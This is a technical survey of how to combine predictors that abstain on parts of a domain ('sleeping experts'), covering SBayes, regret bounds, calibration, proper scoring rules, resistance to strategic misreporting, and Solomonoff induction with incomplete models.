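# Combining Predictors That Each Cover Only Part of a Domain: Accuracy, Calibration and Resistance to Manipulation

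## The problem of combining predictors that know only part of a domain

Forecasters often combine several predictors' probabilities for the same event into a single forecast, using a procedure called an *aggregator*. Much of the theory of aggregators assumes that every predictor can make a useful prediction in every case, but many cannot. A weather model tuned to coastal fog can't usefully predict inland frost, and a program that recognises sports articles by the word "goalkeeper" has nothing to go on when the word is missing. The problem is how to merge many such predictors into one forecast that is accurate, that is calibrated (events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time), and that a faulty or self-interested predictor cannot distort.

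*Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) built on an idea of Avrim Blum's and gave the problem its current form. It calls a predictor that may abstain a *specialist*. A specialist is *awake* on a round when it gives a prediction and *asleep* when it abstains, which is why much of the literature uses the term "sleeping experts". In each round, an adversary picks which specialists are awake, and then picks what each of them predicts. The aggregator makes its own forecast, and then the adversary chooses the outcome. Finally, the aggregator and the awake specialists suffer a loss that depends on how far off they were, while the sleeping specialists lose nothing. Using an adversary makes it possible to prove results without assuming anything about where the data come from, so the results also apply to real weather.

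Their motivating case was sorting news articles by topic, with something like 100,000 words as clues. Most words bear only on the few articles that contain them, so each word gets a specialist that wakes when the word appears. Other fields have met the same object under other names. Chiang and Wyeth (2025), in *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, speak of "incomplete models" and "partial experts", of which sleeping experts are one simple kind. (More generally, an incomplete model fixes some probabilities and leaves others open, so that a whole set of probability distributions fits it.)

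### Loss, scoring rules, regret and calibration

*Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. An 80% forecast of rain has a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats if it rains and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 nats if it stays dry. A 50% forecast has a loss of 0.693 nats either way, and a 0% forecast of something that then happens has an infinite loss.

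Log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. Someone who believes 70% and says so has an expected loss of 0.611 nats, while saying 90% raises it to 0.765. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. One is absolute error, the distance between the forecast and an outcome coded as 0 or 1. The same person has an expected error of 0.42 when saying 70% but only 0.30 when saying 100%, so absolute error rewards exaggeration. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the subject to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. He proposed the squared difference between forecast and outcome, now called the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel also warn that the choice between proper rules matters, because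 two of them can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data is collected.

*Regret* is the aggregator's total loss minus a rival's. If the aggregator has lost 70 nats over a season and its best predictor 68, the regret is 2. But the usual rival, the single best predictor over all rounds, makes no sense here, as Freund and colleagues pointed out, because possibly no specialist is awake on all of them. The remedy is to count only a specialist's own rounds. Write ℓₜ for the aggregator's loss on round t and ℓₜ,ᵢ for that of specialist i. The *awake-round regret* against i is then

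Rᵢ = Σ (ℓₜ − ℓₜ,ᵢ), summed over the rounds t on which i is awake.

Suppose a specialist was awake on 100 rounds out of 1,000 and lost 40 nats on them, while the aggregator lost 43 on the same 100. The awake-round regret is the difference, 3 nats, regardless of what happened on the other 900 rounds. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) still uses this definition. An aggregator that keeps this regret small against every specialist at once does nearly as well as each specialist on the rounds when that specialist is awake.

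A predictor is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a share p turn out true. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a neural network that assigns 200 tumours a 40% chance of being malignant. If the network is calibrated, 80 of them are malignant.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states that, for any proper loss, total loss = refinement score + calibration error. The refinement score is the loss that would remain if rounds were grouped by forecast and each group's forecast were replaced with the frequency observed in that group. It is low when the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes well. The calibration error is the amount by which this replacement reduces the loss.

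### Why silence differs from "50:50"

A stage magician flips a coin repeatedly and may swap in a trick coin between flips. A spectator has to state a probability of heads before each flip, and two friends offer advice. Joe knows that odd-numbered flips land heads 60% of the time. Carl knows that even-numbered flips always land heads. Neither knows anything about the other flips, so each gives those a 50% probability of heads.

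The standard method, Bayesian weighting, gives each friend a weight and forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities. After each flip, it multiplies each friend's weight by the probability he gave to the result, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth (2012), in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, restate the well-known guarantee that with M predictors and equal starting weights, the regret against the best predictor never exceeds ln M, for any data and any number of rounds. With two friends, the limit is 0.693 nats for the whole evening.

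Here is what the forecasts cost on average, in nats, per pair of flips:

| Forecast (odd flip, even flip) | Odd flip | Even flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe (60%, 50%) | 0.673 | 0.693 | 1.366 |
| Carl (50%, 100%) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Equal-weight average of the two (55%, 75%) | 0.678 | 0.288 | 0.966 |
| Joe on odd flips, Carl on even (60%, 100%) | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |

Carl gains 0.673 nats on Joe with each pair, so the ratio of his weight to Joe's roughly doubles each time and typically exceeds 800 to 1 after ten pairs. From then on, the combined forecast is almost identical to Carl's and makes almost no use of what Joe knows. Its loss is 0.693 nats per pair. Fixing the weights at one half each would give a higher loss, because each friend's 50:50 forecast would dilute the other's knowledge.

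The guarantee holds, because the combined forecast is about as good as that of the best friend, Carl. The waste of 0.020 nats per pair is small only because a 60% coin is nearly fair. If odd flips landed heads 90% of the time and Joe knew it, he would lose 1.018 nats per pair, and Bayesian weighting would still drop him. The waste would then be 0.368 nats per pair, more than half of the combined forecast's total loss.

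Saying "50:50" on an even flip is a forecast that the coin is fair, and Joe loses weight because that forecast is wrong. Abstaining should not be treated as a forecast of this kind. To let Bayesian weighting handle abstention, Koolen and colleagues have a sleeping predictor "go with the rest", meaning that it counts as having predicted whatever the aggregator predicts. This convention is the core of the specialist algorithm. It defines the aggregator's forecast partly in terms of itself, but the resulting equation has exactly one solution. On an odd flip, with Carl asleep and the weights equal, the forecast p must satisfy p = ½ × 0.6 + ½ × p, which gives p = 0.6. Carl does not affect the forecast, and his weight stays the same because he did exactly as well as the aggregator. On even flips, Joe sleeps and Carl predicts. The total is 0.673 per pair of flips, as in the last row of the table.

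Treating every combination of friends as a separate hypothesis gives the same figure without silence. Ten friends make 100 ordered pairs, with one friend for the odd flips and one for the even (possibly the same friend twice). Joe-then-Carl is among them, and Bayesian weighting over all 100 has a total loss at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats above that pair's. But the number of combinations grows much faster than the regret bound. If the magician has twenty tricks for twenty kinds of flip, there are 10²⁰ combinations, although the bound is only 46 nats. Splitting each friend into one specialist per kind of flip takes only 200 specialists. Koolen and colleagues report that in related problems, where a few unknown models out of many serve a long list of tasks, running the Bayesian method over all combinations is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method almost certainly does not exist. Freund and colleagues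 used the same approach of representing a huge set of combined experts by a much smaller set of specialists that take turns.

Starting weights also become harder to think about. Most people could say how far they trust Joe, but it is less clear what it would mean to trust the combination of Joe for odd flips and Carl for even ones, especially when two different pairs may make identical forecasts. Someone also has to know in advance that odd versus even is the right way to divide the flips, whereas friends who choose when to speak set the divisions themselves.

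### Low loss, calibration and resistance to manipulation

People want an aggregator to have low loss, but they also want it to be calibrated and to resist manipulation. Anyone who acts on its forecasts needs events given an 80% probability to happen about 80% of the time. Anyone who takes forecasts from strangers, competitors or programs of unknown quality needs to know that a predictor can't gain, or do much damage, by misreporting its beliefs or choosing strategically when to abstain.

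Accuracy, calibration and resistance to manipulation do not guarantee one another. On the magician's flips, a forecaster who always says 80% is perfectly calibrated but loses 1.001 nats per pair. Carl is miscalibrated, because his 50% forecasts come up heads 60% of the time, yet he is more accurate, losing only 0.693 nats per pair. An aggregator that ignores everyone and always outputs 50% cannot be influenced by anyone, but it is neither accurate nor calibrated.

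In terms of the identity above, Carl sorted the flips perfectly but gave one group the wrong probability (refinement 0.673, calibration error 0.020), while the 80% forecaster did not sort them. Foster and Hart (2022) make the general point in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can always make its calibration score arbitrarily small, and they conclude that tests of expertise should use the Brier score instead.

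Calibration is also a poor incentive. Hartline and colleagues consider cases whose true probabilities are scattered between one third and two thirds. The most common measure of calibration error groups cases that received the same forecast. A forecaster who reports every true probability gets an error of at least one third, because almost every group contains only one case. A forecaster who always forecasts 50% gets an error that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Every earlier measure they examined favours the constant forecast, so they constructed one that does not.

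Low regret does not protect against a well-timed lie. Suppose Carl tells the truth for a thousand even flips and then, on one that somebody has bet on, gives heads a 1% chance while knowing it is certain. He is the only friend awake, so the aggregator also outputs 1%. It loses 4.6 nats, which averages under 0.005 per pair over the evening. Its awake-round regret against Carl is still zero because Carl lost the same amount.

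Proper scoring rules are the obvious defence, but they guarantee that honesty is the best strategy only for a forecaster who cares solely about the expected score of its own forecast. Carl also cares about his side bet, and a cautious forecaster also cares about risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that the classic theory assumes indifference to risk, and that the quadratic rule is no longer proper for an analyst who dislikes risk. A proper rule may also offer too small a reward to make research worthwhile for the analyst.

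### Who decides that a predictor is silent

In the game of Freund and colleagues, the adversary chooses which predictors are awake, so their regret bounds hold no matter who makes that choice in practice. But who makes the choice matters a good deal for manipulation.

*Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) lets each expert decide when to stay silent, which it does by giving a special symbol instead of a probability. The expert can base this decision on private knowledge of the limits of its competence, but it can also stay silent whenever a prediction would hurt its record. Experts may also be silent without choosing to be. Koolen and colleagues mention human forecasters who are unreachable or too expensive, and algorithms that run out of memory or take too long.

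An outside process often determines when a specialist is awake, meaning that it makes a prediction. For example, a specialist may be awake only when a certain word appears in an article. Sun and colleagues build each specialist from a predictor and a group of cases, and the specialist is awake exactly when a case belongs to its group. Since groups overlap, several specialists are usually awake together. In *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025), the aggregation procedure "wakes up" specialised temperature forecasts when they are expected to be good. Specialists in these arrangements cannot stay silent strategically, although they can still distort what they report. How well the arrangements work depends on how accurately someone has judged beforehand where each specialist is competent.

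A *gate* replaces that prior idea with a function trained to choose which predictors to use for each input and how much weight to give them. Errors about competence are then the gate's errors, and a predictor that can detect that an input is outside its competence may have no way to signal this.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

Worst-case proofs cover every possible sequence of outcomes, including hostile ones. They bound regret, so they guarantee that an aggregator will be nearly as good as its specialists, which is little help when the specialists are bad. Proofs about idealised reasoners show what incomplete models can achieve in principle, often with far more computing power than any machine has. Proofs about calibration establish when averaging preserves it and when one forecast can be calibrated on many overlapping groups of cases at once, but they don't account for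 participants' motives. Game-theoretic proofs do, but they have to assume what the participants want, and the whole result can depend on an assumption such as indifference to risk.

Experiments with learned gates, and with rewarding models for indicating when they are competent, measure results for particular models and data. A good result is weak evidence of resistance to manipulation unless some predictor in the experiment had an incentive to cheat. Power forecasting, forecasting platforms and commercial routers supply records from systems in daily use, some of them with money or reputation at stake. These records come closest to the conditions that matter, but they are the hardest to interpret because nobody can rerun the same year with a different aggregator.

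## Worst-case proofs for specialist algorithms

Avrim Blum's 1997 algorithm for specialists made yes-or-no predictions and relied on the strong assumption that some specialists never make a mistake and at least one of these is awake on every round. Freund and colleagues dropped that assumption. The adversary in their game can always make the aggregator's loss large, because it picks the outcome last, but only by making the specialists' losses large too. The proofs in this section bound the difference between the aggregator's loss and the specialists' losses.

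### The SBayes algorithm

For log loss, Freund and colleagues adapted Bayesian weighting into an algorithm called SBayes. Each specialist gets a positive starting weight, and the weights add up to one. On each round, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It forecasts the weighted average of the awake specialists' probabilities, after rescaling their weights to add up to one.
2. Once the outcome is known, it multiplies each awake specialist's weight by the probability that the specialist gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that the aggregator gave to it.
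3. It leaves the weights of sleeping specialists alone.

Suppose three specialists have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two are awake and assign probabilities of 90% and 50% to an event, while the third is asleep. The forecast is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.75. If the event happens, the first weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.6, the second becomes 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.2, and the third stays at 0.2. If it doesn't happen, the first two weights become 0.2 and 0.6.

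Either way, the two awake specialists still have a combined weight of 0.8. Weight moves only between them, and a specialist gains weight exactly when it gave the outcome a higher probability than the aggregator did. The computation per round depends only on how many specialists are awake, which matters when there is a specialist for each of 100,000 words and an article contains a few hundred of those words.

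### The regret bound and its proof

When specialist i is awake, step 2 changes the logarithm of its weight by exactly ℓₜ − ℓₜ,ᵢ, the aggregator's loss minus the specialist's. In the example, the first specialist's log weight rises by ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182, which matches the difference between the two losses, 0.288 − 0.105, up to rounding. When the specialist is asleep, its log weight doesn't change. So its awake-round regret Rᵢ is the total change in its log weight.

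Freund and colleagues state their theorem for a whole team of specialists. Let u be any fixed list of shares, one per specialist, that are never negative and add up to one. The aggregator doesn't need to know u. Write u(Eₜ) for the combined share of the specialists awake on round t, and w for the starting weights. Then, whatever the adversary does,

Σₜ u(Eₜ) ℓₜ ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ uᵢ ℓₜ,ᵢ + RE(u‖w),

where the inner sum covers the specialists awake on round t. The last term is the *relative entropy*, Σᵢ uᵢ ln(uᵢ/wᵢ). It measures how far the weights are from the shares, and it is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

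The proof tracks the relative entropy between u and the current weights. On each round, this relative entropy falls by the share-weighted rise in the log weights, which is Σᵢ uᵢ (ℓₜ − ℓₜ,ᵢ) over the awake specialists. If the aggregator does worse than the team by some number of nats, its weights move that many nats closer to the team's shares. The relative entropy starts at RE(u‖w) and can't go below zero, so the total shortfall can't exceed RE(u‖w).

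Giving one specialist the whole share turns the relative entropy into ln(1/wᵢ), which yields the main corollary:

Rᵢ ≤ ln(1/wᵢ).

With 1,000 equally weighted specialists, the awake-round regret against each of them is at most 6.9 nats. With a million, the limit is 13.8 nats. The limit holds for all the specialists at once and does not grow with the number of rounds. Anyone with a reason to favour a specialist can give it a larger starting weight. A starting weight of 0.1 gives a limit of 2.3 nats for that specialist.

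The bound for a team of specialists is tighter than the sum of the bounds for its members. Suppose a team consists of k of the N equally weighted specialists, and exactly one member is awake on each round. If we give each member a share of 1/k and multiply the theorem's bound by k, the aggregator loses at most k ln(N/k) nats more than the team. In the example of the magician with twenty kinds of flip, there are 200 specialists and the best team has 20, so the limit is 20 × ln 10 = 46 nats. Bayesian weighting over all 10²⁰ combinations guarantees the same limit, whereas adding up twenty single bounds would give 106 nats.

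Freund and colleagues found the same saving when predicting each bit of a sequence from the five before it. There are about 4.3 billion rules that predict 0 or 1 for each of the 32 possible five-bit contexts, but 64 specialists, two for each context, give the same bound as a separate expert for every rule.

### Treating a sleeping specialist as an ordinary expert

Freund and colleagues also showed how to convert other algorithms in the same way, provided that the original proof tracks relative entropy. In *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009), Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk avoided the need for a new algorithm by using the "go with the rest" convention from the magician example, in which a sleeper copies the aggregator's forecast. Mourtada and Maillard call this the "abstention trick" in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017).

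With two friends, the resulting equation had exactly one solution, and the same is true in general. Let V be the awake specialists' total weight and A the weighted sum of their predictions. The forecast p must satisfy

p = A + (1 − V) p.

If at least one specialist is awake, the only solution is p = A/V, which is step 1 of SBayes. In the three-specialist example, A = 0.6 and V = 0.8, so p = 0.75. This satisfies the equation, since 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75.

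Ordinary Bayesian weighting then leaves the sleepers' weights alone, as it did Carl's, and updates the others exactly as in step 2.

The regret bound carries over too. On rounds when a specialist sleeps, its imaginary loss equals the aggregator's, so those rounds add nothing to the regret. The ordinary regret over all rounds therefore equals the awake-round regret. Moreno, Brégère and colleagues (2024) write out this argument for general convex losses in *MetaCURL*. The argument turns any algorithm with an ordinary regret bound into a specialist algorithm with the same bound.

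The two conversions are identical for log loss but can differ for other losses. Mourtada and Maillard point out that under squared error, the abstention trick can increase a sleeper's share of the total weight. The conversion of Freund and colleagues always leaves that share unchanged.

### Losses other than log loss

A regret limit that never grows is a special property of some losses, called *mixable* losses. A loss is mixable at rate η if, for any weights and any predictions, there is a single forecast whose loss is at most

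−(1/η) ln Σᵢ wᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ)

whatever the outcome, where ℓᵢ is the loss of expert i. Log loss is mixable at rate 1, with the weighted average as the forecast. Squared error is mixable at rate 2. Chernov and Vovk show that the awake-round regret under any mixable loss is at most ln(1/wᵢ)/η, so for 1,000 equally weighted specialists and squared error it is at most 3.5.

A short proof in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that absolute error isn't mixable for any learning rate η. In the proof, two equally weighted experts predict 0 and 1. A forecast of p has a loss of p if the outcome is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1, so its loss is at least 0.5 for one of the outcomes. Mixability requires the loss for both outcomes to stay within a bound that is below 0.5 for every η (0.38 when η = 1, for instance).

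On fair coin flips, this gap becomes a regret that grows with the square root of the number of flips, and no algorithm can prevent it. Every aggregator's expected loss is 0.5 per flip, or 5,000 after 10,000 flips. Whichever of "always heads" and "always tails" happens to do better will have lost about 40 less than that on average.

So for bounded losses in general, the limit has to grow with the number of awake rounds. For losses between 0 and 1, a theorem in *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) gives a limit of ln N/η + ηn/8 for one of N specialists that is awake on n rounds. Here η is a learning rate, which sets how sharply the weights react to losses. The best rate depends on n, which is a nuisance when some specialists wake a thousand times as often as others. Sun and colleagues avoid the choice with an algorithm that adapts to each specialist's own count of awake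 rounds. For 1,000 specialists and a million rounds, the limits are:

| Learning rate | Specialist awake on 1,000 rounds | Specialist awake on all 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for 1,000 rounds (0.235) | 59 | 29,414 |
| Best for 1,000,000 rounds (0.0074) | 930 | 1,858 |
| Adapted to each specialist (Sun and colleagues) | 476 | 14,983 |

A limit of 930 is almost worthless, because the aggregator can't lose more than 1,000 in 1,000 rounds. The adaptive limits are about eight times the best possible entry in each column, which is a large constant factor, but they don't require knowing in advance how often each specialist will be active.

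The guarantee is better when a specialist is nearly perfect. Freund and colleagues' version of SBayes for absolute error, run with η = 1, has a total loss of at most 1.32 times the specialist's total loss, plus 9.1. If the specialist loses only 5 in total, the algorithm loses less than 16, even over a million rounds.

### Specialists that choose their own scoring rule

Specialists may reasonably disagree about which proper scoring rule to use. Chernov and Vovk let each expert choose its own rule and change it from round to round. The aggregator must do nearly as well as every expert, measured by that expert's own rule. If all the rules are proper and mixable at rate η, the regret limit is ln N/η, the same as when all experts share one rule.

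The *defensive forecasting* algorithm tracks the average of e^(ηR) over all N experts, where R is the regret against each expert. The average starts at one. Before each round, the algorithm looks for a forecast that will keep the average from rising whether or not the event happens. If 0% or 100% will do, it uses that. Otherwise, some forecast in between changes the average by the same amount under both outcomes, and the assumptions about the rules ensure that this change isn't positive. Since the N terms are positive and their average never exceeds one, no term can exceed N, and so no regret can exceed (ln N)/η.

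Sleeping is then a special case in which an expert names a scoring rule that gives everybody a loss of zero. The same method can also keep regret low under several scoring rules at once. With 1,000 experts, one aggregator can keep its regret against each of them below 7.6 under log loss and below 3.8 under squared error. These bounds are only slightly higher than the 6.9 and 3.5 it would get by aiming at just one of the rules.

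### Models that return and experts that arrive late

Specialists also help when the best model changes over time. Suppose 1,000 models forecast 1,000 rounds under log loss, and the rounds fall into 50 segments, each with its own best model. Bayesian weighting over every way of dividing the rounds and assigning the models has a regret of at most 538 nats. Fixed Share comes close to this bound while storing only one weight per model. After each update, it mixes a little of the starting weights back in, so that no model's weight becomes too small to recover.

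Often the same few models take turns being the best. If three models share all 50 segments, full Bayesian weighting over such arrangements would lower the limit to 267 nats, but this is one of the NP-hard problems mentioned in the previous section. In 2001 Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth found an efficient approximation called *mixing past posteriors*. It mixes in a little of the weights from every earlier round, whereas Fixed Share mixes in the starting weights. A model that once did well therefore keeps some weight while it does badly, and regains the rest quickly when it becomes useful again.

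Koolen and colleagues found the first Bayesian explanation for this odd update by using specialists. They create a specialist for every combination of a model and a pattern of waking and sleeping. When awake, the specialist predicts as its model does. There are infinitely many patterns, but with suitable starting weights the algorithm needs to store only two numbers for each model, the total weight of its awake specialists and the total weight of its sleeping ones.

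In the example, their bound is 445 nats if the algorithm is tuned to the number of segments and the number of recurring models. Most of the excess over 267 arises because the specialists aren't coordinated, so each change of segment adds to the bound twice, once for the model that becomes inactive and once for the model that becomes active.

This double counting can cancel the benefit. With 20 segments over 10,000 rounds, the upper limit on loss is 309 nats for three recurring models, compared with 274 for full Bayesian weighting that ignores the recurrence. Actual losses can be much lower than these limits. Koolen and colleagues report that mixing past posteriors does significantly better than Fixed Share in many practical applications.

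Mourtada and Maillard apply the abstention trick to experts that arrive late, such as a newly trained model. They treat a late expert as a specialist that abstained in every round before it arrived. Its starting weight is what it would have been if it had made the aggregator's own forecasts in those rounds, so it isn't penalised for missing them. The algorithm doesn't require the total number of experts in advance.

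With one natural choice of starting weights, the regret against a newcomer under log loss is at most ln m + ln τ + ln(1 + ln T), where m experts, including the newcomer, arrived on round τ, and T is the current round. For one of five experts that arrived on round 500, the limit on round 10,000 is 10.1 nats, no matter how many others have joined since. The trick is less convenient for methods like Fixed Share that move weight between experts, because they would have to store weights for experts that don't exist yet. Mourtada and Maillard give absent experts a weight of zero in those methods.

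### A harder benchmark: the best ranking of specialists

*Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits* (Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma, 2008) uses the best ranking of all the specialists as its benchmark, which is more demanding than any single specialist. Using a ranking means following the highest-ranked awake specialist on each round.

An aggregator can have a low awake-round regret against every specialist and still do much worse than the best ranking. Suppose that foggy and clear mornings alternate, and that three models forecast whether the first flight will leave on time, which it always does:

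- The fog model wakes only on foggy mornings and says 99%.
- The fair-weather model says 90% on clear mornings but 10% on foggy ones.
- The coin model always says 50%.

The best ranking puts the fog model first and the fair-weather model second, and loses 0.105 nats on each clear morning. SBayes soon relies mainly on the fog model when it is awake. But each foggy morning divides the fair-weather model's weight by five relative to the coin model's, and each clear morning multiplies it by only 1.8. After ten pairs of mornings, the fair-weather model has almost no influence left, and SBayes predicts about 50% on clear mornings. It then loses 0.693 nats on each clear morning, 0.588 more than the ranking, so the gap between them grows without limit. Yet its awake-round regret never exceeds ln 3 = 1.1 nats against any of the three models.

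An algorithm can compete with the best ranking by brute force. If at least one specialist is always awake, each ranking is an ordinary expert, so Bayesian weighting over all rankings works. For 20 specialists, the regret is at most ln(20!) ≈ 42 nats, but the algorithm must track 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings.

Kleinberg and co-authors left open whether an efficient algorithm exists when the adversary controls both the losses and which experts are awake. *Learning hurdles for sleeping experts* (Kanade and Steinke, 2012) showed that any efficient algorithm whose average regret against the best ranking shrinks to zero could be turned into an efficient method for learning DNF formulas from random examples. DNF formulas are rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and not D) or …", and learning them efficiently was already a long-standing open problem. Such a ranking algorithm may still exist, but finding one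 would solve that problem too, which would be a major breakthrough.

In a case like the airport's, anyone who anticipates the problem can easily avoid it by adding a copy of the fair-weather model that wakes only on clear mornings. The copy and the fog model then form a team that takes turns, and the team bound keeps SBayes within 2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.4 nats of the best ranking. The general problem is hard because nobody knows which copies to add.

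### Rounds on which nobody competent is awake

If every specialist is asleep, the SBayes formula divides zero by zero, and Chernov and Vovk let the aggregator make any forecast. Regret relative to each specialist counts only the rounds when that specialist is awake, so the guarantees hold however bad this forecast is. A bad forecast still matters to anyone who has to act on it.

A simple remedy is to add a *baseline predictor*, a trusted predictor that is awake on every round, such as one that always forecasts the event's long-run frequency. If it gets half of the total starting weight, the aggregator's log loss over all rounds is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats above the baseline's. Halving the other weights also raises each specialist's limit by 0.69 nats, which is a small increase.

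The aggregator itself could also abstain. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) studies yes-or-no predictions in which a mistake adds a loss of 1 and abstaining adds a loss of c, which is less than one half. The algorithm computes the weighted share of experts on each side. If the majority has a share of q, the algorithm abstains with probability 2(1 − q) and otherwise sides with the majority. For example, it abstains 40% of the time when the majority has an 80% share, and always when the shares are equal.

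Without abstention, the best possible regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds. If the algorithm can abstain and take a loss of c, its expected regret against the best of N experts is at most ln N / (2(1 − 2c)), for any number of rounds. For 1,000 experts, that bound is 17 when c is 0.4 and 173 when c is 0.49. Neu and Zhivotovskiy also prove that no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor when c is between one quarter and one half and there are enough rounds.

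Abstaining is only slightly better than a coin flip, but it makes a large difference because the square-root growth comes from near-even splits, like the one between "always heads" and "always tails". Abstaining slightly reduces the loss in exactly those rounds, enough to satisfy the inequality that defines a mixable loss.

Neu and Zhivotovskiy assume that every expert predicts in every round, but the inequality they prove for a single round is the one that Chernov and Vovk's weight update requires. Combining the two extends the bound to expected regret against each expert over the rounds in which that expert is awake.

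The algorithm abstains when the awake specialists disagree, which is different from abstaining when they don't know the answer. If they all confidently say "yes" about something that none of them understands, the algorithm says "yes" too. It also learns the true outcome after abstaining, which isn't always realistic. For example, a bank that declines to judge a loan application may never find out whether the applicant would have repaid. Neu and Zhivotovskiy note that Corinna Cortes and colleagues had earlier studied a setting where experts could abstain and the outcome stayed hidden whenever the aggregator abstained, but achieved only the square-root rate.

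### What the proofs take for granted

SBayes needs the outcome to update its weights. MetaCURL, an algorithm by Moreno and colleagues, illustrates how much missing information can increase a regret bound. It uses sleeping experts to control systems in a changing environment, such as drone fleets or household water heaters. The algorithm has to estimate how well each expert's plan would have worked, because it never observes this. Combining the experts adds a regret that grows as the square root of the number of rounds T, but if the environment keeps drifting, the bound on the estimation errors grows as T^(2/3). After a million rounds, ignoring constants, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 10,000.

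The proofs also count all rounds equally. A specialist on earthquakes may matter on only one day in ten years, and a regret of 6.9 nats would allow the aggregator to give the earthquake a probability 1,000 times smaller than the specialist did. Chernov and Vovk's theorem allows unequal weights if they are fixed before each forecast. If some rounds matter ten times as much as the rest, the limit on the weighted regret rises tenfold, to 69 nats for 1,000 specialists. The aggregator's probability can still be 1,000 times too small on a single important round, but the weighting prevents this from happening on several important rounds in turn.

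Finally, the regret limits compare the aggregator only with the specialists supplied, on the rounds when they are awake. Under log loss, doubling the number of specialists adds only 0.69 nats to each limit. Pairing each of 100 predictors with each of 1,000 conditions for waking, much as Sun and colleagues pair predictors with groups of cases, would give 100,000 specialists and a limit of only 11.5 nats for each. But all of them would be asleep on any round that meets none of the conditions.

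## Proofs about idealised reasoners that use incomplete models

SBayes competes only with the specialists on its list. *Solomonoff induction*, a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed around 1960, puts every computer program on the list. Each program gives probabilities for the next bit of a sequence, based on the bits so far. A program k bits long has a starting weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so simpler hypotheses count for more. The forecast is the Bayesian mixture of all the programs' predictions. No machine can compute it exactly, but it shows what a learner could achieve with unlimited computing power.

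For a weight w = 2⁻ᵏ, the usual regret limit of ln(1/w) becomes k ln 2, plus a constant. If a 1,000-bit program computes the whole sequence, the mixture's total loss is at most about 693 nats plus that constant, however long the sequence is.

This guarantee doesn't cover a program that explains only some of the bits. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider a sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, as in 11 00 00 11, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The even bits are easy to predict. But a program that predicts them must also predict the odd ones, and if it gives those 50:50 odds, it can lose its weight as Joe did with the magician's coins. Pairing it with a good program for the odd bits would help, but there may not be one, because the odd bits don't have to follow any computable pattern.

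The same problem arises in classification. If a sequence alternates between images and their labels, the rule for the labels may be simple even though nobody can write down a distribution that generates the images.

### How Solomonoff induction can fail to learn a copying rule

Some programs halt, or run forever without producing another bit. The mixture therefore gives some probability to the sequence ending, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one. The counterexample by Lattimore and colleagues uses this shortfall.

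The construction starts with a number n and an empty string, and computes increasingly accurate lower bounds on the mixture's probabilities. Whenever these bounds show that adding a particular bit would give a string with probability above 2⁻ⁿ, the construction adds the opposite bit. Each addition rules out more than 2⁻ⁿ of probability, so the process must stop, at which point neither one-bit continuation has probability above 2⁻ⁿ. The string itself is much more probable, because a short program can produce it from n alone. For n = 20, ignoring constants, the string has a probability of at least 1/400, and the chance that another bit follows it is below 0.1%.

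If we join such strings for larger and larger n and write every bit twice, the resulting sequence obeys the copying rule. At infinitely many even positions, the mixture gives at least a fixed share of its probability to the sequence ending there, so its probability for the correct bit does not converge to one.

The failure is limited, because the mixture assigns the missing probability to "no more bits" rather than to the wrong bit, and the correct bit's probability always stays above some positive constant. Versions of the mixture differ from one another by constant factors, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, suspect that the failure occurs only for some of them.

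Dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum removes the leak. Lattimore and colleagues show that this normalised mixture does learn the copying rule. More generally, if a computable rule is always right when it makes a prediction, and a program can always tell whether the rule applies, then the mixture's probability for the correct bit converges to one on the bits the rule predicts. Their proof relies on an inequality that four other mathematicians had proved but not published. Bauwens and Kuznetsov couldn't find a public version, but they prove their own bounds in a different way, and these imply the same convergence.

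The bounds also show how slow the learning can be. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the errors (the probabilities given to the wrong bit) have a finite sum that depends on the complexity of the rule. They do not always, because on some sequences of copied bits the errors shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. The sum of squared errors is finite, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the rule. The bound is about 10¹⁷ for a 20-bit rule, ignoring constants. By comparison, the errors themselves add up to at most 14 when a 20-bit program computes the entire sequence. Nobody knows whether the exponential growth is necessary. For classification rules that run within a fixed time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a bound on squared errors that grows only slightly faster than k³.

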